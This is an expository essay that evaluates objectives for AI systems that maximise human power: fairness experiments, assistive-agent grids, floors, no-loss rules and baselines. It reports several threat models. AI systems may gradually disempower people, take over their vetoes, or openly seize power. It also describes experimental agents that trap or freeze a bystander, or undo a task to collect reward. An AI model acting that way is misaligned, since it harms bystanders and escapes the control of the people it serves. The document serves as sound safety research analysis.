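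Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who decides how players train, with their consent and for their good, has legitimate power over them. The measure captures much active domination, because forcing people to act against their goals lowers what they can attain. Some philosophers think the ability to control people counts as domination even if nobody uses it. Bales takes no side and focuses on active control. On the wider view, the confiscated vetoes are a clear case of domination, but the measure counts their confiscation as freeing people.

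Heitzig and Potham could reply by drawing on a view that Bales discusses, on which power over people is not domination if whoever holds it uses it for those people's benefit. Bales expects domination partly because he assumes that the AI systems have no concern for human flourishing, and a system built to increase human power is supposed to have that concern. The reply works if the measure of human power captures people's benefit and if people have some way of objecting when it doesn't, but disabling a destroy button removes one way of objecting.

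Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. In Bales's most extreme example, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and govern themselves well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People can live good lives but have no say in almost everything that happens.

Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate the meaning of the word from whether the outcome is bad. He suggests that the answer may depend on whether the AI civilisation is morally good. It may also depend on whether the question is asked before or after the AI systems exist. If they had moral status, it might be just for them to have a greater share of influence once they existed, but people could still have good reason not to create them.

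The measure can also miss disenfranchisement on Earth. Suppose a million and one people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each voter treats the others as voting at random. Each voter's preferred answer then wins with a probability of 50.04%. If the AI system takes over the decision, nobody can influence the outcome, and both answers are equally likely, that probability falls to 50%. Each person's measured power falls by about 0.0023 bits.

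The voters together have lost all control over the decision, but the system can make up for this by giving each of them 0.16% more attainable goals. The loss looks so small because power is measured one individual at a time, and one individual hardly ever decides a large vote. Heitzig and Potham note in a footnote that one could also measure the power of groups to attain collective goals. Measuring group power might capture what the voters have lost, but P as defined does not include it.

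None of this shows that people and AI systems should have equal power. Dworkin rejects equal power as an ideal, even among citizens. He thinks the political influence of a Rockefeller is objectionable because it comes from unjust wealth, not simply because it exceeds other people's. He would see no defect in some citizens having more influence because others trusted their judgement. He also wants officials to lead public opinion on questions of justice, not just follow it.

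By the same reasoning, an AI system with 60 bits is not objectionable merely because people have 6. Whether it is objectionable depends on how it got its power, whether people can hold it to account, and whether they could take the power back. P contains no information about these.

### Losing power to machines or to other people

People could also lose power without any AI system setting out to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Ideologies that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. In the United States, labour's share of national output has stayed near 60% for over a century.

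Institutions depend less on people if AI systems can do the same work better and more cheaply. States funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens, and people without wages have less influence as consumers. Losing influence in one area then causes people to lose it in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. Competition puts any one company or state that holds back at a disadvantage.

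Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools for making and sharing their art than before but little influence within modern states. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

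The Heitzig–Potham measure registers absolute losses of human power but can reward relative ones, since people's power in bits may rise throughout. A system with a good long-range model would object if it predicted that the relative loss would later become absolute. But many systems may each contribute a little to the change. Each would treat the others as part of the environment and could correctly report that its own next step gives people more options.

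*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, argues that power will probably end up with a few humans instead. Its reasoning is that people may stop earning wages, but some will still own the capital and receive the income from AI labour. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among them could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax the wages. Humans would still have the money, so they would determine which culture sells.

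The response also argues that it is hard to see how the leaders of a few states and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems were aligned and told them the truth, since only a few people would need to coordinate and they would have strong reasons to. Its rough guess is that a scenario where alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

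In the comments, a co-author of the paper replies that formal ownership may not amount to control. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king now has little say over them. Rich consumers don't simply dictate culture, because culture also shapes what people want. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money already influence what some of the world's richest people think. And the AI systems of a government or company may serve the institution instead of whoever nominally runs it.

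Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave up power knowing this could happen to them. If that precedent applies, AI systems would gain power through something closer to an open takeover than a gradual drift.

The critical response also makes the strongest case it can for gradual disempowerment and calls it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, hundreds of companies sell AI systems that flatter their users and divert most of what the systems produce to ends that have no value to humans. People adopt beliefs that justify this, and those who object control less and less of the economy. The response still describes such large changes as unlikely.

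On balance, the critics are more convincing about ownership in the near term, because existing law gives the proceeds of AI labour to humans. The replies are stronger on control, because an owner who cannot follow what an AI system does with their property has income but not much power over how the system uses it. A few people could also hold power for a time and later lose it to their AI systems, so the two forecasts may describe successive stages.

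The Heitzig–Potham measure fits the critics' forecast better, because it lowers people's scores when a few humans gain vetoes over them, but not when the same vetoes gradually pass to AI systems that predict they will act considerately.

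## What experiments with fair classifiers and assistive agents found

The case against gap-closing objectives has so far rested on formulas and worked examples. The nearest experimental evidence comes from two fields. In fair machine learning, researchers have trained software to treat groups equally and recorded the effects on each group. In research on assistive agents, they have had a simulated helper increase one person's power and recorded the effect on another person's.

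### How equal error rates can harm patients

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as patients into those at high and low risk of a disease. Its true positive rate, or recall, is the share of true positives it finds, which in this example is the share of high-risk patients it labels as high risk. A common fairness rule requires the same recall for every group. A classifier satisfies this rule if it finds every high-risk patient, but also if it finds none.

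Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Its developers can take the low-risk Black patients it is least sure about and relabel them as high risk. The system then misses fewer cancers, but sends more healthy people for unnecessary scans. If a gap in recall remains when further relabelling would cause too many false alarms, the developers can still close it by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without catching any more among Black patients.

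Developers rarely intend to level down. They usually look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the fairness rule, and changing a doubtful label reduces accuracy less than changing one that is probably right. The most accurate way to make recall equal is therefore to change doubtful labels in both groups, which raises one group's recall and lowers the other's. Raising the worse-served group's recall to the other group's original level would mean overriding labels that the classifier is fairly sure about.

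Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the worse-served group gained and the better-served group lost. They call even such a trade levelling down if the gain did not require the loss. Standard fairness reports make the loss hard to spot because they give the gap between the groups instead of a figure for each group.

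### Image classifiers that got worse for everyone

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that fairness methods worsened results both for people labelled male and for everyone else. They trained neural networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to recognise features such as smiles and eyeglasses. One method added to the training objective a penalty that grew with the gap in true positive rates between the two groups. The table gives averages over 13 features.

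| | Ordinary training | With the fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, better-served group | 73.9% | 56.1% |
| True positive rate, worse-served group | 61.3% | 52.3% |
| Gap in true positive rate | 12.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy, better-served group | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy, worse-served group | 90.1% | 87.9% |

The gap in true positive rates shrank by more than two thirds, but the classifier missed more genuine cases in both groups. The gap in accuracy, which the penalty did not cover, grew from 4.3 to 6.6 points.

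FairMixup narrowed the gap between the two groups' true positive rates from 8.0 points to 3.6, but it lowered the rates from 81% and 73% to 48% and 44%. Domain-independent training narrowed the gap and raised both rates, from 72% to 76% and from 57% to 66%. However, every existing method that Zietlow and colleagues tested lowered accuracy for the worse-served group.

Their explanation is that a large network can label nearly all its training images correctly for both groups, which leaves a fairness rule with nothing to correct during training. The gap appears only on new images, because what the network has learned carries over better for one group than for the other. A rule that uses only the training images can't target that gap, but anything that makes the network worse in general may shrink it.

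Zietlow and colleagues therefore tried adding synthetic training images, mostly of whichever group had the worse results. This raised that group's accuracy slightly, from 90.1% to 90.4%, but widened the gap in true positive rates to 14.3 points. A developer who chose models by that gap would have rejected this method and kept the penalty.

In a harder test with four groups, the same approach raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 62% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. So helping the worst off sometimes makes other people worse off, and a rule against all losses would forbid such help.

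### Tables of data give a different result

Levelling down is not inevitable. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 tasks, such as predicting income or credit risk, that used tables of data instead of images. Across 256 combinations of method and task with one protected characteristic, the share of people who got the favourable decision rose significantly for the disadvantaged group in 64% of combinations and fell in 3%. For the advantaged group, it fell in 52% and rose in 7%.

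The classifiers in this study still made errors on 9% of their training examples on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that the results differed from those for image classifiers because the fairness methods could redistribute these errors during training.

They then applied the strongest method to the disadvantaged group alone, leaving predictions for the advantaged group unchanged. The advantaged group received a significantly larger share of favourable decisions in 19 of 32 tasks than when the method was applied to everybody. The disadvantaged group's share differed significantly in only one task, where it was higher. The gap between the groups' shares was significantly wider in 16 tasks and narrower in only one. The change therefore scored worse on a gap measure even though it helped one group and did not harm the other.

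The additional favourable decisions, about one per hundred people, are still made at someone's expense. If they are loans, the lender bears the cost, which a comparison of the two groups of borrowers does not include.

### Collapsed models and attempts to prevent them

More recent models can fail in cruder ways. *FAIR_XAI* (2026) describes two models that process images and text and were used to assess people for depression. Under one fairness method, at both strengths tested, the models labelled everyone as not depressed and so missed every person who was. The gap between groups fell to zero, and accuracy was 69.6% because that was the share of people without depression.

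*FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that several general-purpose models had small performance gaps between patient groups on chest X-rays because they performed poorly for every group. This resembles equal disempowerment, but without levelling down, since no group's performance was lowered to close a gap.

Some researchers now check whether a fairness method leaves any group worse off than it would have been without the method. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, require that no group have more errors than under a carefully tuned ordinary model. Their benchmark distinguishes methods that help both groups, help one but harm the other, or harm both. Across seven image datasets, many fairness methods did not reliably beat the ordinary model. Training on altered copies of the images worked better, consistently narrowing gaps between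 groups without reducing performance.

A no-harm rule would be riskier for power than for image recognition, because it would protect the power of people who already dominate others. It would stop an AI system from cutting the tenth person in the earlier example from 20 bits of power to 3. But it would also stop the system from abolishing that person's vetoes over the other nine, because that person would lose power even though everybody else gained.

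*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) uses a weaker condition. It considers only models in which no group could do better without another doing worse, and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups. Applied to power, this condition would let the system abolish the vetoes and would rule out a cut in power that helped nobody. It could still permit an enormous cut in exchange for a tiny gain to the weak, if no other action helped them as much.

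A fairness rule can set a minimum rate for each group instead of limiting the gap between groups. Using census data, Mittelstadt and colleagues required a classifier to give favourable decisions to at least a certain share of each sex. As they raised the minimum, the share of women who received them rose until it matched the share of men, which did not fall. The classifier was less accurate than under an ordinary equality rule. They showed these results only on the training data, because results on new data were noisier.

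*OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) applies minimum rates to medical images, where some groups have fewer than a hundred genuine cases. The method is to train several classifiers, adjust each on held-out data so that every group's recall exceeds a minimum such as 70%, and have them vote. The vote provably meets the minimum if every classifier does and if, for each group's genuine cases, it is narrowly right more often than narrowly wrong. The guarantee for equality is weaker, since voting may help one group more than another.

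Small samples require a safety margin. Rystrøm and colleagues' formula implies that a developer who wants 95% confidence of at least 50% recall on 50 new cases needs about 66% recall on the 50 cases used for checking. A minimum level of human power would also need a margin, probably a larger one, because nobody can observe all the goals a person could have attained, whereas doctors can eventually find out who had cancer.

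### A field test in advertising

Advertising resembles power more closely than diagnosis does, because advertisers compete for limited space. In 2022, Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to bring the mix of people who see a housing advertisement closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. Meta's system does this by adjusting advertisers' bids in the automated auctions for each user's attention.

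Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each with a budget of $20 for one day, and declared one advertisement in each pair to be for housing so that Meta would apply the adjustment. In all 18 comparisons by race, the mismatch was above 10% without the adjustment and below 10% with it.

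The adjusted advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12% more. Without the adjustment, one advertisement for a hair product tended to go to Black women. In four of six comparisons of that advertisement by race or gender, both groups saw it less with the adjustment. This is strong levelling down by a system in everyday use, but six comparisons of a single advertisement are weak evidence of how often it happens. The paired advertisements also went to different random samples of people.

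The settlement also counts how often an advertisement appears, not how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect gender balance. Near-copies of a goal can inflate a measure of human power in the same way.

Levelling down was avoidable in two studies of advertising. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated an advertising platform where, in some conditions, an equality rule made men worse off without making women better off. This stopped when the platform also had to show the important advertisements as many times as before, and the platform bore the cost instead. Imana and colleagues split an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

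All these failures involve objectives or tests that reward a smaller gap even if everyone does worse. The Heitzig–Potham measure of present aggregate power, P, is monotone, so it would fall in a collapse like the one in the depression models. The experiments therefore support the warning about gap-closing objectives much more than they count against P. They also show that an objective with a second term, such as accuracy, can still level down. It makes sense to check each person's figure separately, whatever the formula.

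### An assistant, a user and a bystander

Experiments with assistive agents measure power directly, though in very small worlds. Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated five-by-five grids with two people and an AI assistant. The assistant is supposed to help one person, the user, while the other is a bystander. Both people walk towards goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached, and boxes may block their way. The assistant can move boxes and learns either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it.

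Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts at each level of ability.

| What the assistant could do | Increase the user's empowerment | Help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
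| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, an assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing the bystander brought no reward.

The choice of objective mattered most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three moves at a time. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with its efforts to help the user. The calculation of the user's empowerment was already based on the bystander moving at random, so freezing them offered less benefit.

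These percentages measure how often the bystander lost empowerment, but not how much. The last row uses a random assistant as its baseline, which presumably freezes the bystander now and then, so a trained assistant can do some freezing without counting as harmful. The estimates cover only three moves and track how much a person's first move affects where they end up, so they could miss the kind of slow loss of options that worries people about AI.

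### What sharing cost the user

Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. They used 110 layouts where a person needed a key before entering a goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. An assistant that maximised the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest. Across these layouts, the bystander collected significantly more reward for reaching goals, and the user significantly less.

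A sum includes the bystander but, as in the ten-person example, is not inequality-averse. Suppose both people have 2 bits, and an action would raise the user to 4 and lower the bystander to 1. The sum would rise from 4 to 5, so the assistant would take the action. With the inequality aversion parameter ξ at 1, P would fall from 1 to 0.83, so an assistant maximising P would refuse. We cannot tell from the experiment how often the two objectives would have led to different actions in its layouts.

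Yang and colleagues' results show that protecting a bystander can make an assistant less helpful to its user. This was not levelling down, since the bystander gained. In the one layout they show in detail, both people had more empowerment and more reward than with a random assistant, and the user was worse off only compared with having an assistant that ignored everyone else. Customers would make that second comparison when choosing between products, so companies may have little reason to sell assistants that protect bystanders.

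Yang and colleagues note that weighting the two people equally is hard to justify, and that the sum requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do. They also estimated empowerment only for the user and the bystander. An assistant that can freeze someone at will has a great deal of power over them, but that power affects the results only when the assistant uses it.

### What a direct test would need

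Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version of their measure in a small grid with one robot and one person. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch a key and clear the way for the person. This suggests that an AI system can learn recognisably helpful behaviour from a measure of human power alone.

The experiment involved only one person, so it could not test inequality aversion. In that case, P is ξ times the person's bits. The parameter ξ can still affect how the robot handles risk and delay.

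None of the experiments described here combines several people, an inequality-averse power objective and a separate measurement of the AI system's own power. A direct test needs all three, but it could be small. A person who controls 20 independent two-way switches has 20 bits of power, so a simulation could reproduce the ten-person example without a million physical objects.

The simulated AI system should be able to give the nine weaker people more switches (raising the weak), disable some of the tenth person's switches (levelling down), abolish that person's vetoes (freeing people from domination) or take over those vetoes (collecting power itself). The researchers could then train the same system on the gap between people, the plain sum and P with several values of ξ, and compare which options it chose.

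Researchers would need to measure everyone's power the same way under every objective, using a list of goals fixed in advance. They should repeat the measurement with the AI system switched off to see how much of people's power depends on its cooperation. To measure the system's own power, they could train a copy of it to pursue each of a list of test goals and record how many it attains.

The probabilities worked out earlier can serve as predictions for a system that uses P with the maximisation strength β set to 5. With the usual margin of two standard errors, about 60 trials would be enough to distinguish the 37% predicted for cutting the tenth person to 3 bits from the 50% of a coin toss. The same test would take more than 800,000 trials for the 49.9% predicted for a cut to 10 bits.

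Calculating the system's action probabilities directly would be easier than running that many trials. The researchers could then add small errors to its estimates of what the nine can attain and see how easily those errors change its choices.

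## Floors and other guarantees of absolute power

Inequality terms compare people with each other, so an obvious fix is to add a term or constraint that depends on how much power each person has. A designer could set a minimum for each person, reward power itself, forbid losses, or set a minimum for everyone's combined power. The Heitzig–Potham measure instead weights the least powerful people so heavily that gains to others often cannot offset losses to them.

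### A minimum for each person

Suppose an AI system must keep everyone at or above a floor of 3 bits, and its only other aim is to close the gap between the strongest and the weakest person. In the ten-person example, everyone already meets the floor. The system can still cut the tenth person from 20 bits to 3, which closes the gap completely. The floor only stops it from leaving everyone with 1 bit.

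If the nine had started with 10 bits each, the same floor would not stop the system from taking all ten people down to 3. A floor below what everyone already has limits how much power people can lose but gives nobody more. In the original example, a floor of 5 bits would require the system to raise each of the nine from eight goals to 32, but it could still cut the tenth person to 5 bits.

Levelling people down to the floor also leaves no room for error. If the system puts all ten at an estimated 3 bits, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that nobody is really below the floor is one in 1,024.

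### When someone cannot reach the floor

If someone is in a coma and nobody can wake them, no action can guarantee every person a minimum level of power, so the designer needs a rule for comparing shortfalls. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, study the simplest such rule, which counts how many people have enough. They prove that it follows from four requirements, so anyone who finds any of them unacceptable has to reject the rule.

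Two of the requirements are standard. A gain for one person that leaves nobody worse off must not make an outcome worse, and people whose level is the same in two outcomes must not affect how those outcomes rank. The third is that there is some level of well-being for which having everyone at that level is better than having one person below it, no matter what level all the others share. The fourth is that if one outcome is better than another, raising somebody in the better outcome to the highest possible level never makes it the worse of the two, whatever happens to that person in the other outcome.

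The fourth requirement allows large sacrifices for tiny gains, and the rule as a whole violates the Pigou–Dalton principle. Suppose the floor is 3 bits, and two people have 2.5 bits and 1 bit. Moving half a bit from the weaker person to the stronger one raises the number of people who have enough from zero to one. A system that maximized that number would make the transfer, and would then have no reason to help the weaker person, now at half a bit, unless it could raise them to 3.

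Adding up the shortfalls removes the reward for this transfer, because the total is 2.5 bits before and after. Squaring each shortfall before adding makes the transfer count as a loss, because the sum rises from 4.25 to 6.25. Squaring seems the best of the three rules for power, though the result is still unaffected by what happens above the floor.

*Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* points out that standard inequality-averse measures have no threshold, so they cannot give priority to people below one. This applies to the Heitzig–Potham measure of present aggregate power, P, whose relative weights depend only on the gaps between people.

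### The price of levelling down

An absolute term, such as the total number of human bits, rewards power directly. It removes the preference for levelling down only if the whole formula is monotone. If the formula also subtracts a penalty on the gap between the strongest and the weakest person, it is monotone as long as the penalty's weight is below one.

The weight on the gap still determines how much the others must gain for levelling down to improve the score. Suppose the system could cut the tenth person's power to the same level as the other nine's while raising theirs slightly. If the gap has weight w, the change improves the score when each of the nine gains more than 1.7 × (1 − w) bits.

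| Weight on the gap | Gain each of the nine needs | Goals each of the nine can then attain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 bits | 26 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 bits | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 bits | 9 |
| 1 | Any gain at all | Just over 8 |

All of these weights except the last give a monotone formula. But at a weight of 0.9, one extra goal for each of the nine is enough to justify taking about a million goals from the tenth person. A designer who checked only for monotonicity would not notice this.

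The designer could instead rank outcomes by total power and use the gap only to break ties. A loss that benefits nobody would then always count as worse. However, exact ties between estimated totals would almost never occur, so in practice the system would consider only total power and help whoever was easiest to help.

### Forbidding losses

A no-loss rule prevents anyone from falling below a personal baseline, such as the power they have today. It blocks both forms of levelling down. It also blocks the abolition of vetoes that one person holds over others.

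*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a softer version for agents that learn from rewards. It adds to the agent's reward an estimate of how well others could do in the state the agent leaves behind, capped at the estimate for the starting state. The agent therefore loses reward if it reduces what others can achieve below the starting level, but gets no extra reward for raising it above that level.

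When power is measured in bits, this means adding up the lower of each person's current and starting power. The ten people start with a total of 47 bits. In the version of the example where the tenth person holds vetoes over the other nine, abolishing the vetoes takes 9 bits from that person and gives each of the nine 2 bits. The gains don't count, so the score falls to 38. Cutting the tenth person's ordinary options by 9 bits also gives 38, so the rule penalises freeing nine people exactly as much as levelling down that helps nobody.

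Losses can also disappear within a single person's score. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that an agent might still cause harm and then do just enough good to offset it. A person who lost a choice among four towns and gained one among four brands of soup would have the same number of bits as before.

In the basic design by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the agent receives this part of its reward only when it finishes, so it may have a reason never to finish if the result would be bad for others. They prove that it will finish if every step lowers its total reward, it does not discount future rewards, and finishing is possible from every state.

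### Today's power, or power without the AI system?

Research on side effects has compared several baselines, but mostly for penalties on any change to the environment. A no-loss rule forbids only reductions, so the known failures take a different form under such a rule.

An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline has a reason to reverse changes that other people make. *Low impact agency* (2023) calls this the interference problem. A no-loss rule would let people gain power but require the system to stop them from losing it, whatever the cause. If voters were about to remove a powerful official, the system would have to keep the official's power intact. It would also have to prevent ageing, which may be impossible.

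The alternative baseline is what people would have had if the system had never acted. The system then has no duty to rescue the official. But an agent penalised for departing from this baseline may undo its own good work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, retell an example of an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

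A no-loss rule permits such reversals, though it doesn't reward them. Suppose the system has raised the nine from 3 bits to 10 over several years. Without the system they would still have 3, so the rule lets it take back all 7 bits. An inequality term might give the system a reason to do so.

A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing from now on. This removes the system's incentive to undo past gains that would last without it, but also its incentive to clean up after itself. In another example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent leaves the house, and wind through the open door could break a vase. The agent takes the full penalty when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it.

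Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A driver who lets go of the wheel on a motorway will probably crash, so almost any other action looks acceptable by comparison. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests comparing the agent with one that follows the road, but notes that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

Dependence is the equivalent of the moving car for power. The stepwise rule gives the least protection to people who rely on the system most. If someone has 10 bits of power with the system's help but 3 without it, the rule protects only 3 bits. If they forget how to manage alone and could attain only two goals without help, it protects only 1 bit.

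| Baseline | What it gets right | What goes wrong for power |
|---|---|---|
| Today's power | Nobody ends up with less than now | The system must defend the powerful against everyone, including voters |
| Power if the system had never acted | Other people may still take power from the strong | The system may withdraw everything it has given |
| Power if the system did nothing from now on | Protects gains that would last without the system | Offers little to people who depend on the system |

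*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a fourth option, which the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021 for judging an agent's performance. The baseline is how well the agent would do if it always passed the decision to a human. This avoids the motorway problem because a human would be driving. With ten people, though, the designer must decide who receives the decisions, and choosing the tenth person would build that person's dominance into the baseline.

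Lindner and colleagues also note that impact penalties assume an environment that already suits people. That assumption is reasonable when the concern is a broken vase, but not when the designer considers the existing distribution of power unfair. If the objective is meant to correct that distribution, using it as the baseline penalizes the correction. The never-acted baseline has the same problem whenever the inequality would persist without the system.

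### How many losers are too many?

A strict no-loss rule can also leave a system unable to act. In a world where small changes have large effects, almost any action will leave somebody worse off than inaction would. If an action has an independent 1% chance of harming each person, the chance that it harms nobody is about 90% for ten people, but only about one in 23,000 for a thousand.

One way to relax the rule is to limit the share of people who lose. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this share the harm rate, and compares what would happen to each individual under two actions. In the ten-person example, a limit of 10% would allow one person to lose, so the system could cut the tenth person from 20 bits to 3. The harm rate doesn't depend on how much anyone loses, but the paper also defines a harm value, which is the expected size of the loss.

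Comparing each action with every alternative, without a fixed baseline, can produce a circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show this in *Counterfactual Harm* with three tuberculosis treatments. The second treatment is less harmful than the first, and the third is less harmful than the second, but the third is more harmful than the first.

The same can happen with power.

| Policy | First person | Second person | Third person |
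|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| B | 2 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| C | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Moving from A to B, from B to C, or from C back to A harms one person and helps two. A system that always accepted such a move would cycle through the three forever. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce such a cycle. For power, that would mean returning to a formula such as P and giving up the guarantee that no individual loses.

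### A floor under aggregate power

Heitzig and Potham suggest that, instead of maximising long-term power, L, a system could pursue some other aim as long as L does not decrease over time or fall below its starting value. They warn that the system may have no available action that meets this condition. For example, a drought could reduce people's options whatever the system does. Births can also breach the condition if each newborn is added to the list of people, because each additional person lowers P.

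Their appendix gives a more precise test for a system that assists a particular person. An action is permissible if

E[2^(−L′)] ≤ 2^(−ηP) / (1 − γ)

where L′ is long-term power after the action, E averages over what may happen, η sets the aversion to periods of low power, and γ is the system's discount factor. The right-hand side describes a future in which aggregate power stays at its present level for ever. The expected future after the action must be at least as good.

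For permanent changes, when η and the inequality aversion parameter ξ are both 1, the test is that the expected sum of the reciprocals used to compute P must not exceed the present sum, which is 1.125 in the ten-person example. Pure levelling down always raises this sum, so it always fails the test.

An individual can still lose all choice. Suppose one of the nine falls to zero bits, which leaves a single goal, while the other eight rise from eight goals to 64. The sum is 1 plus 8/64, which is again 1.125, so the change passes the test, although a floor for each person would rule it out.

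The test also allows the system to risk everyone's power. If an action would double the number of goals for each of the nine but might permanently leave all ten people with no choice, the system may take it as long as the chance of that loss is below about 6%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much agency people have at a given time from the probability that they lose it permanently. A designer could use that distinction to cap the probability of permanent loss separately, so that gains in the likely case could not justify exceeding the cap.

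Because the test uses the present level of power, its standard changes whenever that level does. After a disaster, the system only has to keep human power at the new, lower level. After a temporary boom, it has to keep human power at the peak, which may be impossible. Fixing L at its starting value avoids both effects but doesn't require the system to preserve later gains.

### Protecting the last choice

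Heitzig and Potham don't build a floor for individuals into P. Instead they rely on steep weights, and they prove a limited guarantee. Suppose one person falls from 1 bit to 0, and so goes from a choice between two goals to no choice. Suppose also that k other people start with 1 bit each. No gain to those others, however large, can make up for the loss if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

The proof uses the sum that determines P, in which a person with 1 bit contributes 2^(−ξ) and a person with zero bits contributes 1. Before the change, the k + 1 people together contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards, the person who lost their choice contributes 1 and the others each contribute more than zero, however powerful they become, so the total is above 1. If the earlier total was at most 1, the change raises the sum and so lowers P.

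Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 in the 2025 version because that value stops the system from taking away someone's last binary choice for the benefit of any one other person. The guarantee can fail when two others benefit. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one falls to zero and the other two rise to slightly more than 2 bits each, or four goals, the sum drops below 1.5 and the system prefers the result. Extending the guarantee to a world of 8 billion people who all start with 1 bit would take a ξ of about 33.

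The guarantee becomes stronger if the others start with more power, because they have less left to contribute. If they start with b bits each, the condition is

k ≤ 2^(ξb) × (1 − 2^(−ξ))

| Starting power of the others | Others covered when ξ = 1 | Others covered when ξ = 2 | ξ needed to cover 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 | 3 | 33 |
| 3 bits | 4 | 48 | 11 |
| 10 bits | 512 | 786,432 | 3.3 |
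| 20 bits | 524,288 | 825 billion | 1.7 |

P protects a powerless minority in a rich society well, even against very large numbers, but it protects people much less when nearly everyone has little. That is the most important case for an objective meant to prevent equal disempowerment.

The guarantee also covers only the loss of the whole bit. Suppose someone who could choose between two goals is left with one for certain and a 27% chance of the other. Once the probabilities are squared, this person has about 0.1 bits of power left. With ξ at 1, raising one other person from two goals to 15 is enough to offset this loss.

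Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only which outcome ranks higher, and the system chooses partly at random. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, and an action would reduce one to zero, leaving that person no choice, and raise the other to 10. With ξ at 1, the action lowers P by only 0.0014 bits. If the maximisation strength β is 5 and the only alternative is to leave both people alone, the system takes the action 49.9% of the time. With ξ at 2, the action lowers P by a whole bit, and the system takes it about 3% of the time. A designer who wants the protection to affect behaviour should therefore set ξ well above the minimum the proof requires.

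### Where steep weights lead

As ξ grows, P comes to depend only on the weakest person, so it becomes almost the same as maximin. For n people, P/ξ is never higher than the weakest person's bits and never more than (log2 n)/ξ below them. For 8 billion people and a ξ of 33, the difference is at most 1 bit.

At that setting, if one person were in a permanent coma with zero bits, raising everyone else from 3 bits to 20 would increase P by less than a billionth of a billionth of a bit. At β = 5, the system would have practically no preference between helping humanity and ignoring it.

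*The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) proves that P is not the only principle with this difficulty. Suppose a designer holds that tiny gains to well-off people never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person, however many people gain, and that copying the whole population should not change how outcomes rank. The designer then has to accept maximin, which favours a tiny gain to the worst off however many others lose a great deal.

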